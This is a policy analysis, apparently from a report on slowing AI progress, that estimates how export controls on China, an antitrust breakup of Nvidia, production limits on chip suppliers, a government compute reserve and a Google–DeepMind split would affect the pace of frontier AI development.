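Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Graylin writes that the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls tightened, but he cites no measurements over time to support this. He also notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in April 2026. That partly reflects price, since he says recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as their American rivals.

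Converting these gaps into time makes them comparable. If compute grows 4x a year, a country with a fifth as much compute as another is about 14 months behind. The table applies the same growth rate to chip output, and bases the gap between sites on when the world's largest site was the size of Horinger.

| Measure | Size of the gap | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI chips, 2024 | 5x | about 14 months |
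| Compute produced in 2026, Huawei and Nvidia | 25x | about 28 months |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 | 14x | about 2 years |
| Performance of Huawei's and Nvidia's best chips | about 7x | 3 to 4 years |
| Capability of the best models, 2023–2025 | – | 7 months on average |

A lag can stay constant even if compute matters. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a country that always has a fifth of its rival's compute would progress at the same speed, 14 months behind. The lag would grow only if the controls also made China's compute grow more slowly than America's.

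### How much of the lag the controls caused

Even without export controls, China might have had less compute than the US. The AI Futures Project cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and it tentatively estimates that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. If compute grows fourfold each year, the difference in spending corresponds to a delay of about a year, and the higher price adds only about four months.

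The controls may have caused more delay than that, because companies can't spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. But some of the shortfall since late 2025 is Beijing's choice, as the unsold H200s show. Isolating the effect of American policy would require knowing what Chinese companies would have bought in an open market.

There is more direct evidence that the controls have slowed individual projects. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia hardware. A company with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips would have had little reason to attempt the switch.

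### Why the capability gap is smaller

The controls have been leaky, so Chinese developers have had more compute than domestic production would suggest. Companies rented and smuggled chips, and built up stockpiles before new rules took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms held more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 restrictions, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. A teardown found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

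Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026, and the November rule could limit access to the rented compute. If this extra compute is the main reason Chinese models have kept up, those models should fall further behind from 2027, provided BIS enforces its rules.

Chinese developers have also needed less compute to reach a given capability. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that performed well for its price. But according to the AI Futures Project, comparisons suggest that some Western models released around the same time were probably even more efficient. It also notes that early reports of a $6 million training budget were later replaced by an estimate of about $1.6 billion. The lower figure covers the final training run of an underlying model, while the higher one covers the company's hardware. DeepSeek developed efficient methods, but it had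 also bought many chips before the restrictions covered them.

Developers also save by copying through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This costs much less than discovering the same abilities independently. Graylin objects that distillation can't explain most Chinese advances, since more than 40% of the world's AI papers come from researchers in China. He adds that American companies copy too, citing Cursor, a coding-tool maker that built one of its models on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. His examples show that American and Chinese developers borrow from each other, but they don't establish how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation.

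Even without distillation, methods spread through papers, job changes and conversations with rival models. The AI Futures Project thinks this keeps the leading companies in the US and China within about a year of one another. Barnett's catalog of innovations suggests that a follower can also test many of these methods with little computing power.

American compute is split among several frontier developers and many other users, so a Chinese developer competes with only part of it. The AI Futures Project forecast that China would pool most of its AI compute in one national project, which could then have nearly as much compute as the largest American developer despite the 5x gap between the countries.

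### What a follower's lag can't show

The seven-month Chinese lag is a poor guide to how long a frontier developer would be delayed by losing four fifths of its compute. A Chinese developer can see which approaches worked elsewhere, train on the outputs of better models and skip many failed experiments, while a frontier developer has nobody ahead of it to copy. If a data center moratorium limited every leading developer at once, new methods would arrive later for all of them, and the delay could be much longer than seven months.

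The comparison works better for a measure that affects only one American company. That company would become a follower and could learn from its unrestricted rivals. It might fall several months behind them while the world's most capable AI arrived almost on schedule.

### Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei has shelved overseas sales of its AI chips because demand so far exceeds supply. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* describes the controls as both a bottleneck and a spur, and reports that some provinces offer electricity subsidies of up to 50% to large data centers that use domestic chips. Inner Mongolia plans to expand its computing infrastructure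 more than tenfold, and the research firm Trivium China (2026) doubts that the plan assumes access to Nvidia chips.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would expand its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to power training as well as inference. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Epoch AI thinks the performance of Huawei's Ascend chips could improve faster than the hardware specifications suggest, because more developers are using the chips and helping Huawei find and fix faults in its software.

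Some of this growth would have happened without the controls. China was subsidizing its chip industry long before they began in 2022, and Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese AI chips improved by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025. Companies' own results also call for caution. Iluvatar CoreX reported that its Tiangai 300 outperforms Nvidia's H200, but only on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026).

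Supporters of the controls point to what China still can't make. SMIC has no EUV machines, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's leading process to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's through 2030. Losing access to TSMC seems to have set Huawei back. Its new Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC than the 910C does, has smaller processors and about half the 8-bit computing power of an H100, compared with about three quarters for the 910C. Memory is an even tighter limit in the short term. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

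The controls have two opposite effects, so both sides can be right. Banning chip imports raises demand for Chinese chips, while banning equipment and memory makes those chips harder to produce. So far, the extra production hasn't replaced what China could have imported. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

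The balance could change in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of advanced chips early in that decade if US enforcement stays mediocre, and that strict enforcement that also covered key equipment and components could postpone this to the late 2030s. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on a very optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production. That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

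## Breaking up Nvidia and other dominant chip firms

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, but breaking it up might not slow AI. The officials who have investigated the company or suggested splitting it want more competition, which normally means more chips at lower prices. For now, a shortage of memory limits how many AI chips anyone can make, so a breakup would mainly change who profits from them.

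### Investigations and calls for a breakup

US authorities have stopped Nvidia from buying a company, but they have never tried to break up Nvidia itself. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm, a British chip designer, and Nvidia dropped the deal two months later. The Justice Department, which also enforces federal antitrust law, opened a wider inquiry under President Biden. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured chip buyers.

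Officials began reviewing two more Nvidia deals in the fall of 2026. In one, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip startup, and hired Groq's top executives instead of buying the company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that officials are asking whether Nvidia did this to avoid a merger review. The other is Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open AI models. Officials want to know whether owning it would let Nvidia control how models reach developers and hurt its rivals.

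The Justice Department has not sued. In November DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a report by Semafor, described the antitrust inquiry as active, with no sign of criminal charges. A subpoena Nvidia received in December is part of a separate investigation of chip smuggling, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). Slowing AI would go against the department's stated policy. Stan reports that when Reuters asked about Hugging Face, the department replied that advancing "Super Intelligence," the White House's term for AI, would remain a priority.

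France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its Nvidia investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, 2026). It also announced a G7 meeting on competition in AI's main inputs (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law. That case concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment.

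President Trump said at an AI event in July 2025 that he had considered breaking up Nvidia to give it some competition, and had then learned how hard that would be. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the idea in December 2026, telling CNBC that "maybe the right answer here is we get more competition," as reported in The News International's *Could Nvidia be broken up?* (2026). She also argues that Nvidia's importance to the economy is a reason to split it, according to Curi (2026) in *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment*. Warren favors slower AI and backed a pause on advanced AI in September, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*, but her case for a breakup is about competition and corporate power.

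Warren expects to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January 2027. The committee oversees export controls and can issue subpoenas, but it can't break up a company. A breakup would take a court order or a new law, and Trump would probably oppose both. Curi reports that in November Trump intervened to have Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive after a resignation, because Trump feared for the stock market.

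### What a court could separate

Nvidia sells more than processors. Its networking equipment, much of it from Mellanox, lets thousands of processors work on one training run. NVLink, a faster connection, joins the processors within a rack. Programmers write code for the chips with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which works only on Nvidia's GPUs. Moving code to another company's chips is expensive, and this lock-in is the core of the Justice Department's inquiry, according to a December 2026 commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng.

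Nvidia also finances its customers. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia could face an antitrust suit over its arrangements to help small cloud companies buy its chips. *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Nvidia's chips, investments and financial guarantees as sustaining companies worth trillions of dollars.

A court could order Nvidia to sell its networking business or its stakes in customers. It could also split the chip business into two competing companies, the only one of these measures that would directly create a second seller of Nvidia-type GPUs. Milder orders seem more likely. The ifeng commentary notes that a judge ordered Microsoft split in two in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order and the case ended with limits on Microsoft's conduct. The commentary suggests that Nvidia might have to publish the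 source code of CUDA's compiler, open NVLink to other chipmakers or sell part of its networking business.

### Why more competition could mean more chips

A company without rivals can earn more by selling less at a higher price. Suppose buyers' demand for chips follows

P = 100 − Q

where P is the price and Q is the number of chips sold, and each chip costs 20 to make. A monopolist's profit is the margin on each chip times the number sold, or (80 − Q) × Q. This is highest at Q = 40, which gives a price of 60. Selling a 41st chip would mean lowering the price of the other 40.

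If a court splits the monopolist into two equal rivals, each chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given the other's output. That is half the difference between 80 and the other's output, so each makes 80/3, or about 27 chips. Together they sell about 53 chips at a price of about 47. With many competing sellers, the price falls to the cost of 20 and sales reach 80.

In this example, splitting the company raises output by a third. If compute grows 4x a year, a third more chips equals about two and a half months of growth, so AI capabilities that depend on compute would arrive up to that much sooner. Full competition would double output, which equals six months of growth.

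A limit on production changes the result. If the factories can make only 35 chips, the monopolist, which would otherwise make 40, makes 35. Two or twenty competing firms would also make 35 in total. The price is 65 in each case, because that is what buyers will pay for the last chip. If the chip designers compete for factory space, though, they bid up what the factories can charge and may not keep the margin of 45.

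| Sellers | No factory limit | Limit of 45 chips | Limit of 35 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monopolist | 40 chips at 60 | 40 at 60 | 35 at 65 |
| Two equal rivals | 53 at 47 | 45 at 55 | 35 at 65 |
| Full competition | 80 at 20 | 45 at 55 | 35 at 65 |

Nvidia charges far more than its chips cost to make. Its gross margin was 75% in its 2025 fiscal year, compared with 67% for the monopolist in the example. But even if factory capacity weren't a limit, a breakup would probably increase chip output less than the example suggests, because Google's TPUs already compete with Nvidia's chips and Nvidia's biggest customers are large enough to bargain.

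### Which shortage limits chip production

In late 2026, AI chips fit the case in the table's last column. Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027, as it has been since TSMC expanded its advanced packaging. In October, a DIGITIMES headline attributed Samsung's record quarter to higher prices rather than more chips, and indicated that buyers would get no relief before 2028. This fits the example, in which the owner of the scarce input makes higher profits without producing more.

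TSMC's most advanced production lines are also full, but they limit AI less than the supply of high-bandwidth memory does. AI companies can get more space on TSMC's lines by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they already buy almost all high-bandwidth memory, so there are few other buyers to outbid.

A breakup in 2027 would therefore add few chips, but no breakup is likely to happen that soon. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. AT&T's breakup took effect in January 1984, about nine years after the government sued. If a suit against Nvidia began in 2027 and took as long as either case, a breakup would come in the 2030s. By then memory makers may have caught up with demand, and splitting Nvidia could add to the supply of chips. ASML's warning that it can't meet demand in 2027 or 2028 suggests that some shortage might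 last longer.

A breakup could also shorten or prolong the shortage, though it's unclear which. Smaller chip designers would have less bargaining power, so memory makers and TSMC would keep more of the profit and could spend it on new factories. But a single customer with Nvidia's money can order years ahead, which makes a new factory less risky to build.

### How a breakup could slow AI

A breakup is most likely to reduce chip output if it leaves two monopolies where there was one. Suppose a court separates Nvidia's processor business from its networking business, and buyers need both products. Each company then adds its own markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. With the same demand and the same total cost of 20, the two companies together would sell only about 27 complete systems at a price of 73. That is nearly a quarter below the factory limit of 35, so this breakup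 would slow AI even during a memory shortage. The lost output equals about ten weeks of growth at 4x a year.

The risk is modest for networking, because Broadcom and others sell competing equipment. CUDA is a harder case. Nvidia gives the software away because it earns money on the chips, but an independent CUDA company would have to charge for it. A court could avoid this by making CUDA free for any chipmaker to use and adapt. That would make rival chips better substitutes for Nvidia's and would, if anything, speed up AI development.

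A breakup could also delay new chips. Nvidia releases a new or improved generation about once a year and designs its processors, connections and software to fit together. In one of its systems, NVLink connects 72 processors so closely that a program can treat them almost as one. After a breakup, engineers who now settle specifications with colleagues would have to agree on them with other companies, and some engineers would leave during the reorganization. If the computing power that a dollar buys improves by about 30% a year, a chip that arrives a year late sets developers back by about ten weeks of growth in computing power. This estimate assumes they have no other supplier and that their purchases are limited by money rather than by the supply of memory chips.

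Two smaller companies might do less research than one large one. In the example, the monopolist earns a profit of 1,600 before paying for the chip's design, while each of the two rivals earns about 711, so a design that costs 1,000 would be worth paying for only if there were no rival. This hardly applies to Nvidia because it is so large. It spent $12.9 billion on research and development in its 2025 fiscal year, about a tenth of its revenue, so a company half its size could pay for all of that work.

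The best-known study of this question in the chip industry, Goettler and Gordon's *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), modeled the market for PC processors and estimated that their quality would have improved slightly faster, by 4.2%, if Intel had had no rival. Even without a rival, Intel would have had to compete with the processors it had already sold, because PC owners replace a computer only when a new one is clearly better. Nvidia is in a similar position, since its customers already own millions of its chips.

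Stopping Nvidia from financing its customers would reduce the money available for chips, but during a shortage other buyers would take most of the chips those customers gave up. If demand in the example fell by 10 (to P = 90 − Q), the monopolist would still make all 35 chips and sell them for 55 each. It would cut production only if demand fell further, while fully competitive sellers would keep making 35 until demand had fallen by 45. A breakup that created real competition would therefore make chip output less sensitive to a fall in AI investment, the opposite of what a supporter of slower AI would want.

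Ending Nvidia's financing of small cloud companies would still change who gets the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent some of their hardware from these companies, so they might fall behind Google and Meta without much change in the world's total compute.

Selling parts of Nvidia could also involve foreign regulators. China imposed seven conditions when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, two of them secret, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says Nvidia also agreed not to move critical technology to the United States, though he hasn't specified which technology or whether the promise still holds. A company that bought Nvidia's networking business might need China's approval too, and China could demand new conditions or delay its decision.

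### Whether Google's and Amazon's chips could fill the gap

If a breakup disrupted Nvidia, developers would turn to other chips. Google is the furthest along, training its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million TPUs, and it also trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI has relied more on Nvidia, but in the same month it agreed to buy large numbers of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs.

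Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs all use high-bandwidth memory, as Nvidia's chips do, and TSMC makes the most advanced processors for all four companies. While memory is scarce, Google and Amazon can't make many more chips unless Nvidia makes fewer. If Nvidia did, they could buy the memory it no longer needed. The shortage that keeps a breakup from speeding up AI would therefore also limit how much a breakup could slow it.

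The switch would take time. Memory makers sell much of their output under contracts signed well in advance, TSMC needs months to finish an advanced processor, and developers have to adapt their software. If Nvidia provided two thirds of new AI compute, a badly managed breakup cut its output by a quarter, and rivals replaced half the loss, the world would have about 8% less new compute than otherwise. That is roughly three weeks of growth at 4x a year. Even if rivals replaced none of the loss, it would equal less than seven weeks of growth.

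If a breakup disrupted Nvidia, Google would probably gain the most, since it has its own chips, software and data centers. The disruption would most hurt developers that depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The industry could become more dependent on Google, which also develops frontier models, even though the breakup was meant to reduce concentration in AI chips.

### TSMC, ASML and the memory makers as levers

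A government that wanted fewer AI chips would do better to limit production than to split up a chip designer such as Nvidia. Production is limited by ASML's machines and by the factories of TSMC and the three memory makers, and no competitor could replace any of these companies quickly. But they are poor targets for antitrust law. In the United States, a monopoly is illegal only if the government can show that the company won or kept it by shutting out rivals. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines largely because no other company has managed to build one.

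Limits on ASML would take years to affect AI, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they already have and new ones take time to install. Holding ASML's shipments at the 2026 level would mean about a third fewer new machines in 2027 and 2028 than the company had hoped to ship. Much of the effect would fall on phones and computers. The effect on AI would be larger if the limit covered machines for memory factories, since makers of advanced memory also use EUV machines.

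Limits on TSMC would be faster but even less selective. If the company had made half as many advanced processors in 2025, it would still have made about four times as many as the leading AI chip designers used. Phone and computer makers would have run out long before AI developers. A limit on advanced packaging would be more selective, because AI chips use most of it.

Restricting the supply of high-bandwidth memory would come closest to directly controlling the supply of AI chips. AI uses nearly all of this memory, three companies make nearly all of it, and its supply already limits how many AI chips can be made. Cutting that supply by a tenth would cut AI chip production by roughly a tenth, until designers found ways to use less memory in each chip. Competition law normally works against such limits. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing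 the prices of ordinary memory chips. If memory makers agreed to hold back output, they might slow AI more than a breakup of Nvidia would, but they would be breaking the same laws that Samsung and Hynix broke.

The United States, where the most AI development takes place, also doesn't directly control these companies. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, Taiwan regulates TSMC, and South Korea is home to the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory. The United States can pressure all of them through the export rules it already uses to keep chips from China. Using those rules to reduce the total supply of chips would mean asking Taiwan and South Korea to shrink their most valuable industries, and most of the lost sales would have been to American companies.

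### A government compute reserve

Sastry and colleagues discuss a way to control the supply of chips without restricting production. A government could set up a compute reserve that buys chips to influence the pace of AI development. Chips in the reserve can't train models. If the government later wanted faster progress, or to support particular uses such as safety research, it could release some of them.

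Buying chips for a reserve would be effective during a shortage, because factories couldn't quickly make more to replace them. It would also be expensive. Suppose the world's compute would otherwise grow 4x in a year, which means adding three times the existing stock. If the logarithmic growth rate were halved, the compute in use would only double, so users would add an amount equal to the existing stock. The reserve would have to buy the other two thirds of all new chips.

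Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026. Buying two thirds of them, about 3.9 million, would cost around $157 billion at $40,000 each. The reserve would also have to buy Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips. A year of these purchases would delay AI by about six months if compute alone drives progress, and by about three months or less if algorithms can keep improving without more compute.

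The reserve's purchases would raise chip prices. In the example, 35 chips are available, and a reserve that bought two thirds of them would raise the price from 65 to 88. Chip companies would earn over a third more, and they and their suppliers would have the money and a reason to build more factories. The reserve would then have to buy more each year to have the same effect. It could avoid paying for the rest of the chip by buying only memory, but it would have to outbid Nvidia, whose margins let it pay far more for memory than it does now.

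Stored chips are also a compute overhang, since a new government could sell them all at once. This danger shrinks as the chips become outdated. If new chips deliver 30% more computing power per dollar each year, a chip stored for three years is worth less than half its original price. By then the government would have lost most of its money, but releasing the reserve would add much less to the compute developers already had.

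## Separating Google from DeepMind and cloud companies from AI developers

Google designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power from its data centers and develops frontier models through its laboratory, Google DeepMind. Splitting up these businesses would end DeepMind's privileged access to Google's money and chips, which might slow DeepMind. AI development as a whole would probably slow much less, because Google's chips would keep running and other developers would pay to use them.

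### The proposal to undo the DeepMind merger

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in 2014. Competition authorities didn't review the purchase, because merger rules mostly apply to companies with large sales and DeepMind had almost none. In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

Some people who worry about AI's risks have proposed that regulators review both steps and consider reversing them. Most of their stated reasons would fit any competition case. They cite Google's dominance in AI research, the smaller choice of employers and partners since 2023, and DeepMind's handling of 1.6 million British patients' records. They also note that companies sometimes give up businesses they have bought, as Meta did when it spun off Kustomer, a software company, about a year after buying it.

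The legal basis for separating Google from DeepMind is weak. Britain's competition authority normally has four months after a deal becomes public to start an in-depth investigation. It forced Facebook to sell Giphy, a library of animated images, but it had begun reviewing that purchase within weeks. US law sets no such deadline, yet the Federal Trade Commission failed in 2025 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Merger law hardly applies to Google's 2023 combination of DeepMind and Google Brain, since Google already owned both laboratories.

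People who want slower AI also disagree about whether a split would help. Supporters expect it to make scaling more expensive for DeepMind, because developers rely on large technology companies for money, data and compute. Some add that these companies push their laboratories to move faster, so DeepMind and OpenAI might find it easier to agree to slow down than Google and Microsoft would.

Critics expect a split to create another competitor. Google had two AI laboratories until 2023, and if it lost DeepMind, it could rebuild the other one. An independent DeepMind would also have to earn its own money, whereas a laboratory funded by advertising profits can afford research with no immediate commercial use. Executives whose company had just lost billions of dollars in an antitrust case might avoid even meeting their competitors to discuss a slowdown, for fear of another case.

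The argument about commercial pressure has weakened since 2023. Google was slow to turn its research into products then, but it has since built DeepMind's Gemini models into its search engine, phones and office software. The argument that Google would rebuild is stronger, because a split would leave it with the chips, data centers and profits. A court could prevent Google from rebuilding by banning it from developing frontier models, which is a much harsher measure than a sale.

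A split could slow AI development at first and speed it up later, because reorganization disrupts work immediately while new competition takes years to have its full effect.

### Structural separation across the industry

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* proposes rules for the whole industry rather than for a single company. The institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants to stop dominant firms from abusing their position in AI and energy. It recommends structural separation, closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, and rules that would stop large cloud companies from favoring their own products. It doesn't present these measures as a way to slow AI.

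The table lists the institute's main options for separation, with their likely effects on frontier AI.

| Rule | Most affected | Likely effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies may not develop large general-purpose models | Google | One leading developer slows down, and some of its chips go to others |
| Large technology companies must sell their cloud businesses | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Existing chips get new owners, who have less money from other businesses for expansion |
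| Model developers may not enter related AI markets | OpenAI, Anthropic | Developers lose some revenue |
| Chip designers may not invest in AI developers | Nvidia | Some developers lose funding, but others buy the chips |
| Large technology companies may not own data centers or energy companies | All hyperscalers | Construction slows until other owners take over |

The last rule would probably cause the most delay. Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and few buyers could afford that much hardware. But property investors already build data centers and lease them to technology companies. If hyperscalers could still sign long leases and own the chips inside, construction could continue much as before.

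### What outside investors could replace

The cost of running an independent DeepMind would depend mostly on its compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting that much compute at $2 an hour per H100-equivalent would cost about $28 billion a year. If DeepMind then quadrupled its compute while each dollar bought 30% more, the annual cost would rise to about $85 billion.

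Investors recently provided that much money to one developer. In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Anthropic also received $16.3 billion in revenue from customers in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. DeepMind could presumably raise a similar amount from investors, and Google might become its largest customer. But $81 billion would pay for less than a year at the higher rate, and later share sales would depend on how investors felt about AI at the time.

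Anthropic also still depends on platform owners. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has promised three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses the capacity. Of that, $121.3 billion goes to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and the rest to Microsoft. The share sale raised less than a third of the total commitment. Google had an option to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

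Some of this money comes with commercial conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. So a developer that a platform owner funds but doesn't control may face as much pressure to earn money as one that relies on the stock market. The chip company Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip rent through another $42 billion of notes, whose 9% interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash as it comes due. A rule that stopped only cloud companies from investing in developers would still allow this kind of supplier credit.

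OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026 from investors that included Amazon and Nvidia. Strict separation would have barred both from investing, so OpenAI would have had to raise their share elsewhere or grow more slowly.

Separation might also reduce the hyperscalers' own spending, if they build data centers partly to develop their own models, but Amazon's plans suggest that this effect would be limited. Amazon isn't among the five largest frontier developers, yet it planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, compared with up to $205 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Anthropic's commitment to Amazon equals half of Amazon's planned spending for 2026. Long contracts like this give a cloud company a reason to build for a developer it doesn't own.

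### Chips, data and users

After a split, DeepMind would find Google's chips harder to replace than its money. DeepMind trains Gemini on Google's TPUs, and it can plan its models together with the team that designs the chips. As a separate company, it would have to compete with Anthropic and other customers for TPUs. It could switch to Nvidia's chips, but it would have to adapt its software, and the memory shortage limits the supply of those chips too.

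Losing direct access to Google's data would hurt DeepMind less than it once would have. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that user data no longer drives progress at the frontier. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, using problems and virtual environments that engineers create. Google's search records and YouTube videos would still be useful to DeepMind, but it could license them.

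An independent DeepMind would also need a way to reach Google's users, and contracts work reasonably well for this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers, as Rijo notes, though all three also offer their own. Google would have a strong reason to keep buying Gemini, at least until it developed a replacement.

### Where DeepMind's compute would go

A split that halved DeepMind's compute would set it back six months if compute grows 4x a year. Google would then have about 790,000 H100-equivalents to rent out. If it divided them equally between OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's compute would rise by about 23% and Anthropic's by about 33%, based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Those gains equal about two months of normal growth for each company.

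In this example, the most capable AI could arrive slightly sooner than without the split. If DeepMind had been the leading developer, the split would cause some delay, but only until OpenAI or Anthropic reached the point where DeepMind would have been. Google could also keep the chips for a new laboratory, which would need time to hire researchers and catch up.

A split delays everyone for longer only if it leaves fewer chips in use for frontier AI. That could happen if Google built fewer data centers or if the chips went to advertising and video instead. It could also happen if separation took money away from every leading developer at once.

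### How US courts have treated Google

A court would have to order the split, and US judges have refused to break up Google even after finding that it broke the law. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying phone makers and others to make it the default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser.

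Mehta refused in September 2025. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, though not for exclusivity, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. He reasoned in part that AI products had begun to threaten Google's position in search. If judges see frontier AI as a source of competition, they are unlikely to break up an AI developer to create more.

In November 2024 the Justice Department asked the court in the case to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the request four months later, saying that a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences for AI.

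Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling itself. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

In September 2026 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to make Google sell its advertising technology, although she had found that Google forced publishers to use it. Vaheesan, whose organization supported the government in both cases, argues that the judges left Google with the tools it had used to break the law. US authorities have now failed in all three recent attempts to break up large technology companies, including the Meta case, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not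 A Close Call'*.

A case over DeepMind would be harder to win than any of these. The government would have to show that Google has a monopoly and that DeepMind contributes to it. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI could each plausibly claim to have had the world's best model at some point in the past few years.

### AT&T and the 1956 consent decree

The closest precedent for separating a dominant company from a leading laboratory is AT&T, which ran the American telephone network as the Bell System. AT&T's local operating companies bought equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. Its research arm, Bell Laboratories, developed the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system.

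In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department lobbied against a breakup, and the case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its existing patents without charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The free licenses covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force.

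Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied whether other companies built on these patents. They counted how often new patents cited Bell's, and used similar patents from other companies to estimate what would have happened without the decree. Citations rose by 17% over the first five years, or about 1,000 in total. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from large, established companies by only about 6%.

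None of the increase came in telecommunications equipment, the market the government had wanted to open. Bell's operating companies still refused to connect telephones that Western Electric hadn't made, so competitors couldn't sell their products even with free access to Bell's patents. Bell had no such control outside telecommunications. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping the commercial chip industry get started.

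A similar order against Google would be a poor way to slow AI. If a court made Google license DeepMind's methods for free, other developers could use them immediately because they already have chips and customers.

### The 1984 breakup

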